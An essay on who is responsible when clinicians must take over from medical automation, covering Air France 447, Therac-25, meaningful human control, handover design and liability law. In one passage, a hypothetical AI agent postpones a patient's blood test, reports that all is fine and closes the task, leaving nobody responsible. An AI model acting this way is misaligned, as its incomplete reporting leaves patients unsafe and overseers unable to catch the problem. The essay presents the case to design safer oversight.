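One of Elish's two main examples is Air France 447, whose crew held the aircraft in a stall after the autopilot disconnected. She accepts that the pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that the system had primed them to fail. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, which weakens manual skills. Meanwhile, regulators still assigned responsibility as they had before automation. She quotes the American rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

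She also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. A hospital could likewise blame a nurse if a drug pump gave the promised two minutes' notice, whatever the nurse was doing at the time.

Her other main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, and the instrument they relied on instead misled them. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error.

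Elish also describes a medical case in which the operators mostly escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't. The technicians could only have known from patients who felt pain. The story also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

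This works against the nurse in version C. People would probably forgive a nurse who had no cue, but this nurse had a cuff reading that anyone can point to afterwards, even though it was only weak evidence of a dropped sensor at the time.

Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and a few chosen accidents can't show how often operators become crumple zones. Companies can also be blamed, as when the French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus, though that took 17 years. Calling an operator a crumple zone doesn't prove the operator innocent. The Air France pilots, for example, had a stall warning and enough height to recover.

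### Has responsibility moved from developers to doctors?

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on clinicians to review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They imagine an endocrinologist who sees a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care, but if the endocrinologist overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and they face liability if the tool is right.

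The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this kind of review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that it assumes clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software at the same time. Evidence such as the lung pathology trial described earlier, in which pathologists caught few of the AI's errors, supports their doubt. In the Lancet paper *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that such oversight is often a cursory approval that reassures people more than it protects them.

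It is harder to show that responsibility has moved, because doctors answered for their diagnoses before AI existed and a developer could say that nothing has changed. But the endocrinologist, who used to answer for one reading of the scan, now has to judge the software's reading too. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, points out that regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of making sure an AI system is safe but leave a large part of it to the individual clinician.

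### The case for holding clinicians responsible

Intensive-care nurses accept a job that includes responding when a patient collapses or a ventilator fails, and nobody thinks they are excused because the emergency was sudden. On this view, an AI controller is one more machine that can fail, and anyone who accepts the role accepts blame for doing it badly. Many doctors see their own work this way. In *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, an interview study, most participants agreed that responsibility for care stays with the doctors and their team. *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, takes the same position.

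Patients also need someone to turn to. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most patients focused on who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress. A distant software company can't easily do that, so someone who knows the patient has to explain what happened and fix what they can.

Excusing clinicians might also make them less vigilant. The colorectal study reports a concern that doctors will feel less responsible for decisions made with AI, though it didn't measure this. The effect could be large. If expecting to answer for a miss doubled the chance that each look at the patient prompts a check, from the 20% assumed earlier to 40%, four looks would catch the slipped sensor 87% of the time instead of 59%.

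These arguments are serious, but they don't justify blaming whoever was nearest. A nurse who accepts a rescue role agrees to do what a competent nurse can do, and no nurse can make norepinephrine work faster. Nurses also rarely choose the controller or how many patients they have. A clinician can explain what happened to a family and help them without having been at fault.

The vigilance argument is the strongest of them, but it applies only where more effort would have made a difference. Fear of blame does not help the nurse in version B, and it may lead staff to hide mistakes that others could learn from. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) advises assuming that operators act in good faith on the information they have, because many accidents happen when every part of a system is working as intended.

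### Blame for an earlier choice

People can be to blame for a harm even if they could no longer prevent it when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink before driving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility. The driver met the conditions for blame when choosing to drink, though not at the moment of the crash, so we trace the blame back to that choice.

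Suppose a doctor switches on a blood-pressure controller for a patient whose condition the manual excludes. The controller fails an hour later, while the doctor is operating on someone else and can't leave. The doctor is still answerable for using the controller outside its operating domain, because they had the time and information to decide otherwise.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects that tracing often fails because people couldn't have known, when they made the earlier choice, where it would lead. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that the problem is much smaller once we look closely at what they needed to know. A nurse who silences the cuff alarm at midnight can foresee that a dangerous fall in pressure might go unnoticed, and that seems enough, even though the nurse can't foresee that a sensor will slip 20 cm two hours later.

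The nurse is seldom the only person who made such a choice.

| Who | Earlier choice | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Didn't compare the sensor with the cuff (version B) | Sensors at the wrong height had already harmed patients |
| Hospital managers | Gave one nurse two patients and a controller that needs a response within two minutes | How long staff take to leave one patient and reach another |
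| Whoever set the unit's alarm policy | Let staff switch off the cuff alarm | The cuff was the only separate check on the sensor |
| Regulator | Accepted the developer's takeover time without a realistic test | Boeing's four-second assumption had failed in the 737 MAX |

These people had weeks to decide and could ask for advice, so they usually meet the two conditions for blame more fully than a nurse at night does. But not all of them did wrong. For example, a manager who tested the staffing and found that it worked may have acted reasonably.

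### Could nobody be responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

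The usual reply is that several people share the responsibility. Porter and colleagues say that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions across the system's life, unless we allow it to "simply evaporate". That is more a demand than an argument, since wanting someone to be responsible doesn't make anyone responsible. A better reply is that developers may be to blame for a particular error they didn't predict if they knew that errors of that kind were likely and released the system without reasonable protection.

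Matthias's argument doesn't fit the blood-pressure controller, which follows a fixed formula. Anyone who knows that the sensor has dropped 20 cm can work out what the controller will do. The argument is stronger for an image reader that misreads scans from a new scanner with high confidence, but even there somebody decided to connect the scanner, with or without testing it first.

Sharing responsibility for a patient's death can still leave the family dissatisfied. If ten people each skip a small precaution, each may deserve only a little blame. And if everyone took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame, which also happened in medicine long before AI.

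### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers want designers to prevent responsibility gaps from arising. They use the term "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two necessary conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
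- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must have a proper moral understanding of the system.

The slipped sensor breaks the tracking condition because the doctors want enough pressure to keep blood flowing to the patient's organs, but the controller is holding a false reading at 65. The tracing condition depends on understanding, so a nurse beside the controller who doesn't know how it can fail doesn't meet the condition. An engineer far away who does know might meet it.

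Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 documents that applied the idea of meaningful human control to health. When the documents specified who exercises control, they usually named clinicians (25 mentions) rather than patients (5) or designers (4). They mostly described designers as making control possible for others (19 mentions). Most passages didn't say who was in control, and only eight documents mentioned tracking or tracing. The documents date from 2016 to 2021 and show what their writers expected, not what hospitals do.

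Hille and colleagues conclude that health does not yet have a robust concept of meaningful human control. They want institutions and patients to have a larger part in it. They warn that people may use the label to justify a system without asking whether it is ethical to use that system in a given setting.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a more practical proposal, which says clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. These needs closely match the conditions for blame, since the first concerns what a clinician can know and the others what they can do. A hospital that fails to meet them has weak grounds for blaming the clinician.

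### Judging the three versions

In version A, the nurse knows from the alarm that something is wrong, so blame depends mainly on how much control the nurse had. As in court, a nurse who finishes paperwork first is blamed more than one who is holding another patient's airway open. People may disagree about a nurse who comes at once but spends three minutes working out which reading is false. It seems right to forgive that nurse, because a competent person in a hurry could easily do the same.

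In version B, the alarm came too late for the nurse to be blamed for the death. The developer is more to blame, because its controller masked the problem until the patient collapsed. But the dose may have been drifting down for some time before the alarm, and whether the nurse should have noticed that is the same question as in version C.

In version C the nurse had control, since there was plenty of time to check the sensor. The dispute is over whether the nurse's ignorance was their own fault. Wieland (2020) describes two rival views in *Ethics of ignorance*. Volitionists blame people for ignorance only if they were aware they needed to find out more, while attributionists blame them if the ignorance came from a lack of moral concern. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy finds the usual volitionist account too narrow and ties control to a person's capacities. On his view,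 people can be to blame for missing something they should have noticed and were able to notice.

| What the nurse does | Volitionist | Attributionist | Rudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects the sensor but puts off checking it | To blame | To blame if they didn't care enough | To blame |
| Doesn't look at the cuff out of indifference, without thinking that they should | Not to blame | To blame | To blame if they could have noticed the gap |
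| Sees the gap and honestly puts it down to a badly fitting cuff | Not to blame | Not to blame | Depends on their training and workload |

The nurse in the last row is the most realistic, and Rudy's view seems the most useful here because it considers the nurse's circumstances. If the hospital taught staff to check the sensor whenever the readings differed, and the nurse had time to do it, the nurse deserves some blame. If nobody taught them that, most of the blame belongs to the people who decided what to teach.

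People who agree on all of this may still disagree about how much the patient's death should count. Most patients with a gap between the two readings have a correctly placed sensor. A nurse who ignored the gap in one of those patients behaved exactly like the nurse in version C, but nobody died. Anyone who judges conduct alone has to blame both nurses equally, which many people would find hard.

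## What would a safe handover to a clinician require?

Many of the people who share the blame for a failed takeover made their choices weeks earlier, when they designed the machine or planned the staffing. The most complete model they could copy is the Level 3 car. Under UN Regulation 157, it has six technical parts that together make it reasonable to rely on the driver. Hospitals already have something like most of these parts, but each is less useful at the bedside.

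| Part of the model | What medicine has now | What a full equivalent would look like | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | A list of approved uses and excluded patients | The machine checks the conditions itself and hands back when one lapses | The machine can't detect some conditions, such as the sensor's height |
| Takeover request | Alarms | A signal with no other use, sent to a named person | It competes with every other alarm on the ward |
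| Lead time | No common minimum | A time based on measured takeovers plus the treatment's own delay | It varies with the patient, and a sudden fault allows none |
| Check that the person is ready | Almost nothing | The machine runs only while a named clinician has accepted the role and is within reach | A nurse can be within reach and have both hands full |
| Safe fallback state | A preset rate or manual mode | A holding treatment chosen for each patient, with a time limit | An unstable patient may not stay safe on it for long |
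| Event recorder | Device logs and the health record | One timed record of requests, acceptances and doses, linked to the patient's outcome | It doesn't show what the clinician could see |

An operating domain works only if the machine can detect when it has left that domain. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes doing this with delegation criteria. The AI would act alone on cases that meet the criteria and only support the clinician on the rest. This suits image reading, where software can check the patient's age or the make of the scanner. It suits the blood-pressure controller less well, because only a person can see whether the sensor is level with the heart. Ong and colleagues add that automatic landing systems have explicit failure modes and standard alerts, but they leave open whether engineers can build comparable limits into generative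 AI.

Medicine has no common counterpart to the camera that tracks a driver's eyes. The simplest substitute is probably to have a named nurse agree at the start of each shift to take over when needed, and to run the controller only while that nurse or a named deputy is on the unit. This would establish who was supposed to respond, but not whether they were free to, since the nurse could be on the unit but holding another patient's airway open.

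### How a ward differs from a road

A car stopped on the hard shoulder can usually wait for help, but a patient who depends on norepinephrine deteriorates if the pump stops. Even changing an empty syringe carries a risk. IVTeam's *Vasoactive drug syringe infusion pump changeover* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 review by Li and colleagues, which warns that the change can interrupt the flow of vasoactive drugs and destabilise the circulation. A medical fallback therefore has to be a treatment, like the preset rate described earlier, and someone has to work out how much time it gives a clinician to take over.

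A driver also has only one car to take over, while a nurse may have to take over several machines at once. In version B of the blood-pressure case, the nurse needed 100 seconds to reach the patient and change the dose. If one power fault made the pumps of the nurse's two patients hand back control together, the second patient would wait 195 seconds for a new dose and another 180 for the drug to work, a total of 375 seconds when the patient can tolerate only 240. A hospital that staffs for one request at a time will be short of people whenever several machines share a fault.

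The person who switches on a car's automated driving system is normally the one who takes over from it, but on a ward that person may have gone home. A request to take over that arrives at the change of shift could go to a nurse who has left, or to one who has just met the patient. The system needs an up-to-date list of who is on duty, and the outgoing nurse needs to tell the next one what the system has been doing.

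Finally, clinicians often can't see at once whether a takeover helped, the way a driver who brakes can. A radiologist who overrules an AI may wait days for a biopsy result, and may never hear about a patient who was sent home. Staff therefore learn little from their own takeovers, and a hospital can't easily tell whether a good result came from judgment or luck. The log has to be kept long enough to compare it with the outcome. The EU's six-month minimum would run out before many cancers missed at screening came to light.

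### York's four questions

*1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, design guidance for healthcare from the University of York, reduces a handover to four questions: when to hand over, to whom, what to pass on and how. The questions come from a project on self-adjusting drug pumps in intensive care. The project team worked through the task with an anaesthetist, an intensive-care nurse and a pharmacist, then interviewed ten more clinicians (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020, *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*).

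In York's example, an insulin pump predicts that it won't be able to control a patient's blood sugar. It adds an alert to the health record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and the pump's forecast. The blood-pressure case is harder because the controller appears to be working.

#### When to hand over

Sujan and colleagues ask whether a pump should warn staff only after it has failed or much sooner. Sooner is far better for the slipped sensor. If the sensor suddenly drops 20 cm, the display jumps from 65 to 80 while the patient's real pressure is still 65. A warning at that point would come while the patient is still unharmed, because the controller has not yet cut the dose. In version A, the request came only after the real pressure had fallen to 50.

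The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* recommends two kinds of limit. The machine may cross a soft limit, but doing so signals that a handover is coming. It must never cross a hard limit. Here, a sudden jump in the reading could be the soft limit, prompting an extra cuff measurement and a request to check the sensor. The hard limit could forbid the controller to cut the dose by more than a quarter until the cuff confirms that the pressure has risen. (The quarter is an invented figure.)

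Making requests earlier also produces more false ones, because most patients with a gap between the two readings have a correctly placed sensor. A new gap should be more informative than one that has lasted all day, but a developer would have to measure how much more.

The figures for version B give an estimate of the lead time. Doubling the nurse's 100 seconds, to leave a margin similar to the nuclear time margin, and allowing five minutes for the drug gives 200 + 300 = 500 seconds. A request would have to come more than eight minutes before the patient suffered harm.

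#### Whom to hand over to

The request should go first to the bedside nurse, because someone has to be in the room to check the sensor. If the nurse doesn't accept it within a minute, it should go to a second named nurse, and then to the doctor on call.

Repeating an alarm in the same place is not enough for a safe handover. Patient Safety Learning summarises an English safety investigation into the care of Stephen, a 45-year-old hospital patient with cancer. His portable pump gave him no pain relief for six hours and gave eight warnings in that time.

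#### What to pass on

The nurse needs the reason for the request, the recent doses and both pressure readings over time. A useful message would say that the sensor reads 80 and the cuff 65, that the pump is holding the dose, and that the nurse should check the sensor's height first. A display that showed only the sensor's reading in large digits would draw attention to the number most likely to be wrong.

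#### How to hand over

Under York's guidance, designers should specify a transfer state, which is what the machine does until someone takes over. The guidance lists three options, and their effects depend on information the controller doesn't have.

| While waiting, the pump... | If the sensor has dropped | If the pressure has really risen |
|---|---|---|
| keeps adjusting the dose | The real pressure falls towards 50 | The dose is right |
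| holds the current dose | Safe if the drop has just happened, but too low if the dose has already fallen | The pressure stays somewhat high |
| returns to the last known good dose | The dose is probably right | The patient may get too much drug |

Holding the dose is the best choice when the reading first jumps, because a few minutes at 80 are less dangerous than a fall to 50. The choice is harder an hour later, when the dose has already fallen. The guidance also recommends limiting how long the transfer state lasts.

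After the takeover, the pump can switch off or stay in "hot standby", ready to resume. For this patient, it should resume only when the sensor is back at heart height, the two readings agree about as well as they did before, and the nurse restarts it.

This design depends on the cuff because a controller with only one source of pressure readings has nothing to compare them with. Without the cuff, someone would have to check the sensor's height on a schedule and whenever staff turned the patient.

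### Handing back control before it is too late

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, propose a general rule for when a machine should lose authority. They focus mainly on agents that manage patients over days or weeks, and argue that a series of sensible actions can add up to an unsafe situation.

Their example is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test is due. An agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but if closing the task removes the only reminder and nobody is responsible for the postponed test, the patient may keep taking a dose that is no longer safe.

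Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to put things right the recovery margin. It has three parts:

- Biological reserve: whether the patient's body and the time window for treatment still allow an effective correction.
- Operational reserve: whether staff can monitor, review, reach and rescue the patient in time.
- Epistemic reserve: whether enough reliable information remains to recognise the problem and choose a response.

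A large reserve of one kind doesn't make up for a critical shortage of another. In version C of the blood-pressure case, the operational reserve is fairly good because a nurse is on the unit and has time to act. But the epistemic reserve is poor because the main display is wrong, and the biological reserve shrinks while nobody notices the error.

The agent's permissions should narrow while clinicians still have enough time to act. Liu and Liu describe four states, in which the agent acts freely, acts under restrictions, only recommends, or leaves control to a person. Suppose a clinic needs four days to contact the warfarin patient, arrange a test and review the result, and adds three days in case something goes wrong. If no test is booked seven days before the final deadline, the agent would lose permission to postpone the test again or change the dose, but it could still contact the patient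 and make recommendations. These times are invented, and Liu and Liu leave such thresholds to the clinicians responsible.

A separate supervisory service would enforce these limits, and the agent could not alter them. A clinician would have to renew the agent's powers for a stated purpose and period, even if a measurement had improved.

Liu and Liu also set a stricter test for when a takeover is complete. The clinician must have worked out the relevant facts and accepted responsibility for the unfinished tasks. Silencing an alert doesn't count. If nobody accepts, the request goes to a backup while the restrictions stay in place. Accepting the tasks doesn't settle who is legally liable.

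Liu and Liu's rule addresses Elish's complaint that autopilots count as working correctly once they have given the specified notice. Under the rule, the machine's side of the handover would not be finished until a person was actually in control. In an emergency, though, the nurse should treat the patient first and complete the confirmation afterwards. Liu and Liu allow for this by sending critical cases straight to the usual urgent-care team.

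Nobody has tested the proposal, as Liu and Liu acknowledge. They suggest interrupting agents at random and at risky moments, then timing how long clinicians take to accept responsibility and checking whether they find the unfinished tasks. The tests would compare a warm takeover, by someone who has been involved from time to time, with a cold one, by someone new to the case. They would also compare clinicians who have only the health record with those who get a structured handover. Such trials could show that the extra requests take more attention than they are worth, or that staff start approving everything out of habit.

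The proposal should work better in the warfarin case than in the slipped-sensor case. Software can easily detect an overdue test because the date is in the record. A supervisory service that relied on the slipped sensor would receive a steady reading of 65 and classify the margin as healthy.

### What handovers between doctors can teach

There is reasonable evidence that a fixed structure helps when clinicians hand patients to each other. One example is I-PASS, a programme for doctors in training in North America, whose name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points so that the other can correct any mistakes.

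In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied I-PASS in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and measured errors for another six months. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
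| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

The first two falls are too large to be chance, while the last two could easily be. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as before. The study had no control group, so another change in the same year may have caused the falls. But unpreventable harm stayed roughly level, as expected if better handovers were the cause, and the doctors who classified the errors didn't know which period each came from. Error rates fell clearly at only six of the nine sites.

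*Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (ACP Hospitalist, 2022) describes a later programme in 32 hospitals, run with outside coaches in two waves of 16 hospitals, each lasting 17 months. *Study: I-PASS Handoff Program Helps Reduce Patient Harm* (Healthcare Innovation, 2022) says reported harm related to handovers fell by 47%. That figure depends on what staff noticed and reported, so it is weaker evidence than the first study's review of patient records.

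I-PASS is a sensible checklist for what a machine should pass on, and Liu and Liu use it that way, but its benefit may not carry over. A doctor can tell that a colleague has misunderstood when they repeat something wrongly, but a pump can only check whether the nurse pressed the right button. The doctors using I-PASS also met at an agreed time, on wards outside intensive care. In version B, a 2.5-minute conversation would take more than half of the four minutes the patient has. I-PASS also did not clearly reduce medication errors, the kind most relevant to a drug pump.

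### Practising for a failure

Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of regular work without AI, in addition to the unannounced breaks described earlier. Hospitals would use the results to measure each clinician's unaided performance. Without this baseline, a hospital can't tell whether anyone has lost a skill, but few hospitals now measure it for qualified staff. One exception is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

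They also want simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians practise deciding when to trust, question or override it. Debriefs would then review the decisions staff made with AI. Some eye surgeons already rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery in simulations, but usually without a fixed schedule. Ong and colleagues suggest withholding AI tools from trainees until they have basic competence.

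These proposals come from an opinion article. Automatic controllers keep blood pressure in range better than manual dosing does, so practising manual dosing on real patients would probably mean their blood pressure is out of range for longer. This is a strong reason for clinicians to learn on a simulator first and to keep bedside practice short and supervised.

York's guidance recommends dry runs on the unit as well as simulation elsewhere. A dry run at three in the morning would test the hospital's backup arrangements as well as the nurse, because it would show whether the second person on the list comes when called.

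Training is likely to help clinicians more when an alarm alerts them to a problem than when they have to notice it themselves. Sujan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burnett and colleagues, in which drivers received training and specific instruction on the limits of an automated car. Within a week they relied on it anyway and spent most of their time on their phones or reading. Nurses who had practised with the blood-pressure controller might find the dropped sensor quickly after an alarm, but still not check for it on a quiet night without one.

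### When taking over is the less safe choice

All of this assumes that a person can improve matters by stepping in, but RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory specialists, argues that this may be wrong for fast or very precise tasks. In robotic eye surgery, for example, a surgeon who intervened might not know exactly what the robot was doing and would have little time to decide, so it could be safer to leave the surgeon out of immediate control of the movement.

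The chapter recommends continuous oversight instead, along with periodic reviews of past results for individual patients or groups. The robot would also need its own safe response to a fault, such as withdrawing the instrument, because no person could act in time.

Reviews of past results are slow to detect problems. Suppose a robot's complication rate rises from 1% to 3%, and the hospital investigates whenever it finds three or more complications in 100 operations. Only about 58% of reviews would catch the rise, and about 8% would trigger an investigation even if the rate had stayed at 1%. By the time of the review, all 100 patients have already had their operations. Liu and Liu recommend similar monitoring for agents, but add that comparing a system only with its own past can miss a defect present from the start. They suggest comparing its results with those of similar patients under human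 care.

The argument for leaving the surgeon out is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the robot's automatic response works. A developer should have to test that response against realistic faults, alone and in combination, before using it in patients. The same applies to the pump in version B of the blood-pressure case, which must itself protect the patient.

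## Could the law treat clinicians as it treats fallback drivers?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat until the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do it. A medical version of the rule might read like this:

*A clinician is not liable for what an approved system does until it has issued a proper takeover request and enough time has passed to act on it. Until then, a named organisation answers for the system.*

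The British rule protects drivers only from prosecution. Prosecutors rarely charge clinicians, who have more to fear from negligence claims and licensing investigations, so a medical version would have to protect against those too.

### What the rule would need

A regulator would first have to approve an operating domain for each system. The protection would not cover a doctor who knowingly used the system outside that domain.

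The law would also have to define a takeover request. The five requirements in the British Act are a reasonable start, as long as the time to respond accounts for how long the drug takes to act. If a valid request ends a company's responsibility, the company has an incentive to issue one at the first hint of trouble, and nurses already hear far too many alarms. Regulators would have to limit needless requests as well as late ones.

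In Britain, a driver who claims immunity has to prove when the vehicle asked them to take back control. The same rule would be unfair to a nurse, because the hospital or the developer holds the machine's log. A medical law could instead presume that no proper request was made unless the log shows one.

Finally, the named organisation needs insurance, or the family may win a claim against a company with no money. Choosing that organisation is harder than it is for a car, because one company may make the controller, another the pump and a third the sensor, and hospital staff connect them. The developer of the controller is probably the best choice, since it decides how the controller responds to a reading.

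### How clinicians differ from drivers

A driver must take reasonable care not to injure other road users, but has no general duty to look after their health. A clinician has agreed to help a particular patient, and so must examine them, watch for changes and act if they get worse. These duties continue when a machine takes over dosing.

This makes an immunity hard to draft. Suppose it covers the dose that the controller gives. In version C, where the controller fails silently, the family could instead sue over the nurse's failure to check on the patient. If the immunity doesn't block that claim, it protects the nurse from very little, because lawyers can describe almost any silent failure as a failure to watch. If it does, the nurse has less legal reason to watch a very sick patient. The law would have to specify which tasks pass to the machine. For example, adjusting the dose could pass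 to it, while examining the patient would stay with the nurse.

Most clinical AI doesn't take over a task in this sense. Lagioia and Contissa (2020), in *The strange case of Dr. Watson*, rate IBM's Watson, a system that suggested diagnoses and treatments, on four functions. Watson gathered and analysed information fully automatically, but it only offered a ranked list of options, and people carried out the treatment by hand. A doctor using such a system is more like a Level 2 driver than a Level 3 one, but has more control than either, because nothing happens until the doctor acts. The road rule would therefore not help the clinicians whom Lawton and colleagues mainly had in mind when they wrote about liability sinks.

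It would also give developers a reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge. Lawton and colleagues point out that a system presented as clinical support is already cheaper and quicker to bring to market than a diagnostic one. If that label also determined who paid compensation, a developer could add an approval button and describe its product as advisory, much as carmakers have turned to Level 2+.

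In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, Xu (2026) proposes classifying systems partly by how people use them. Human review would count only if the reviewer had the time, information and competence to judge the output, and did not approve nearly everything. If clinicians accepted more than 95% of a system's recommendations, regulators would have to review whether to treat it as autonomous.

Xu offers the 95% figure as a starting point, but the acceptance rate is a poor measure of oversight. In the earlier example, the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20 and accept the other 98%, which would trigger the review. The clinician accepted only 89%, which would not trigger it, but missed 8 of the 20 errors. Regulators would learn more by planting known errors, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and counting how many the reviewers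 catch.

Immunity also removes someone the patient could have sued. On British roads, the insurer pays instead. In a hospital, the patient could lose both the claim against the nurse and the vicarious claim against the employer, which fails if the nurse did nothing legally wrong.

Careful drafting could avoid this by barring claims against the nurse personally while leaving the hospital liable. English courts have accepted a similar split. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman was injured at work by her husband's negligence. Spouses could not sue each other at the time, but the Court of Appeal let her recover damages from their employer.

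### Other ways to divide the liability

Most other proposals leave the clinician open to a claim and change who else has to pay.

The American Medical Association (2019) wants liability to rest with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous systems, it considers this to be the developer, which it says must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, for instance by carrying suitable insurance. It also says an organisation should be liable if it requires clinicians to use a system and this prevents them from reducing the risk. A resolution for the Association's 2026 annual meeting still lists this policy.

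The case for it is good, because a developer knows most about how its software fails and can correct a fault in every hospital at once. But the association represents doctors, who would benefit. A developer also cannot control how many patients a nurse looks after or whether anyone checks the sensor's height.

According to Lawton and colleagues, Smith and Fotheringham argued in 2020 that it is not "fair, just and reasonable" to make clinicians the sole focus of liability. They proposed that clinicians and developers pool the risk through an insurance scheme, with contributions based on actuarial estimates. Such a scheme could pay a family before anyone had determined who made the error.

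The main objection is that sharing the cost of harm weakens the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a developer pays half of every claim and could prevent $1 million of harm by spending $600,000 on a better alarm. The alarm would save the developer only $500,000, so installing it would lose the developer $100,000. Charging developers with bad records more would help, but insurers have few claims on which to base the higher charges.

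Lagioia and Contissa would match liability to the level of automation. As each task passes to a machine, liability for doing it badly would shift towards the organisations that design, deploy, maintain and certify it. A doctor could normally rely on a system that had passed the European Union's most demanding certification. They cite a 2012 ruling in which Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation took a similar view of devices with a CE mark, except where a defect was obvious. Under their proposal, a doctor would lose this protection by negligently ignoring an alert, or by following advice despite good evidence against it.

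This is fairer than a single rule for all AI, but it leaves a gap in cases like the slipped sensor. Lagioia and Contissa consider a case in which a system receives wrong information and may be unable to detect the error. They conclude that neither the staff using the system nor its developers seem to be liable. They add that a developer might be liable if the interface doesn't warn that critical information is missing, but a slipped sensor still supplies a reading.

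Xu's proposal has three tiers, in which the developer's liability rises with the system's autonomy.

| What the system does | Who is primarily liable |
|---|---|
| Summarises records or drafts routine messages | The hospital |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | The clinician and the developer, in proportion |
| Acts without meaningful human review | The developer, under strict liability |

A blood-pressure controller would belong in the last tier. Strict liability means the patient does not have to prove negligence, which would require training data and test records that patients can't realistically get. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or another supplier that contributed to the harm.

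Strict liability might discourage companies from building autonomous systems. Xu would give some protection to developers who meet eight safety standards, by presuming their product is not defective unless the patient shows otherwise. But this protection applies only in the middle tier, so it gives developers one more reason to describe an autonomous system as advisory. Xu acknowledges that nobody has tested how developers would respond.

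The last option is enterprise liability, under which the hospital is liable for negligent care even if no particular employee is blamed. American legal scholars proposed it for medicine generally in the 1990s. The hospital buys the AI system, sets the staffing and keeps many of the records. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system-based approach to negligence might be better for both patients and clinicians.

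Xu objects that hospitals may lack the technical ability to detect or prevent faults in a model that someone else built. This objection is strong for a large language model but weaker for the blood-pressure controller, because hospital staff position the sensor and could check it. A hospital could also insist on a contract that makes the developer repay it for design faults.

### Companies that already accept some of the risk

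IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, makes software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Imaging Technology News reports that the company bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. Digital Diagnostics has welcomed the American Medical Association's view that developers of autonomous AI should assume liability. The risk is relatively easy for the company to accept because a patient with a worrying result can see an eye specialist, and nobody has to take over within minutes.

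Doctronic, an American company, is testing AI that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Fortune (2026) reports that the pilot covers 190 common medications. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category. After that, the AI can work independently, and the company checks a random 10%. "We will take the risk," Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK. The company says that its malpractice insurance covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor.

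The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out more of the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, and in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Party | Position under the pilot |
|---|---|
| Patient | Keeps all existing legal remedies |
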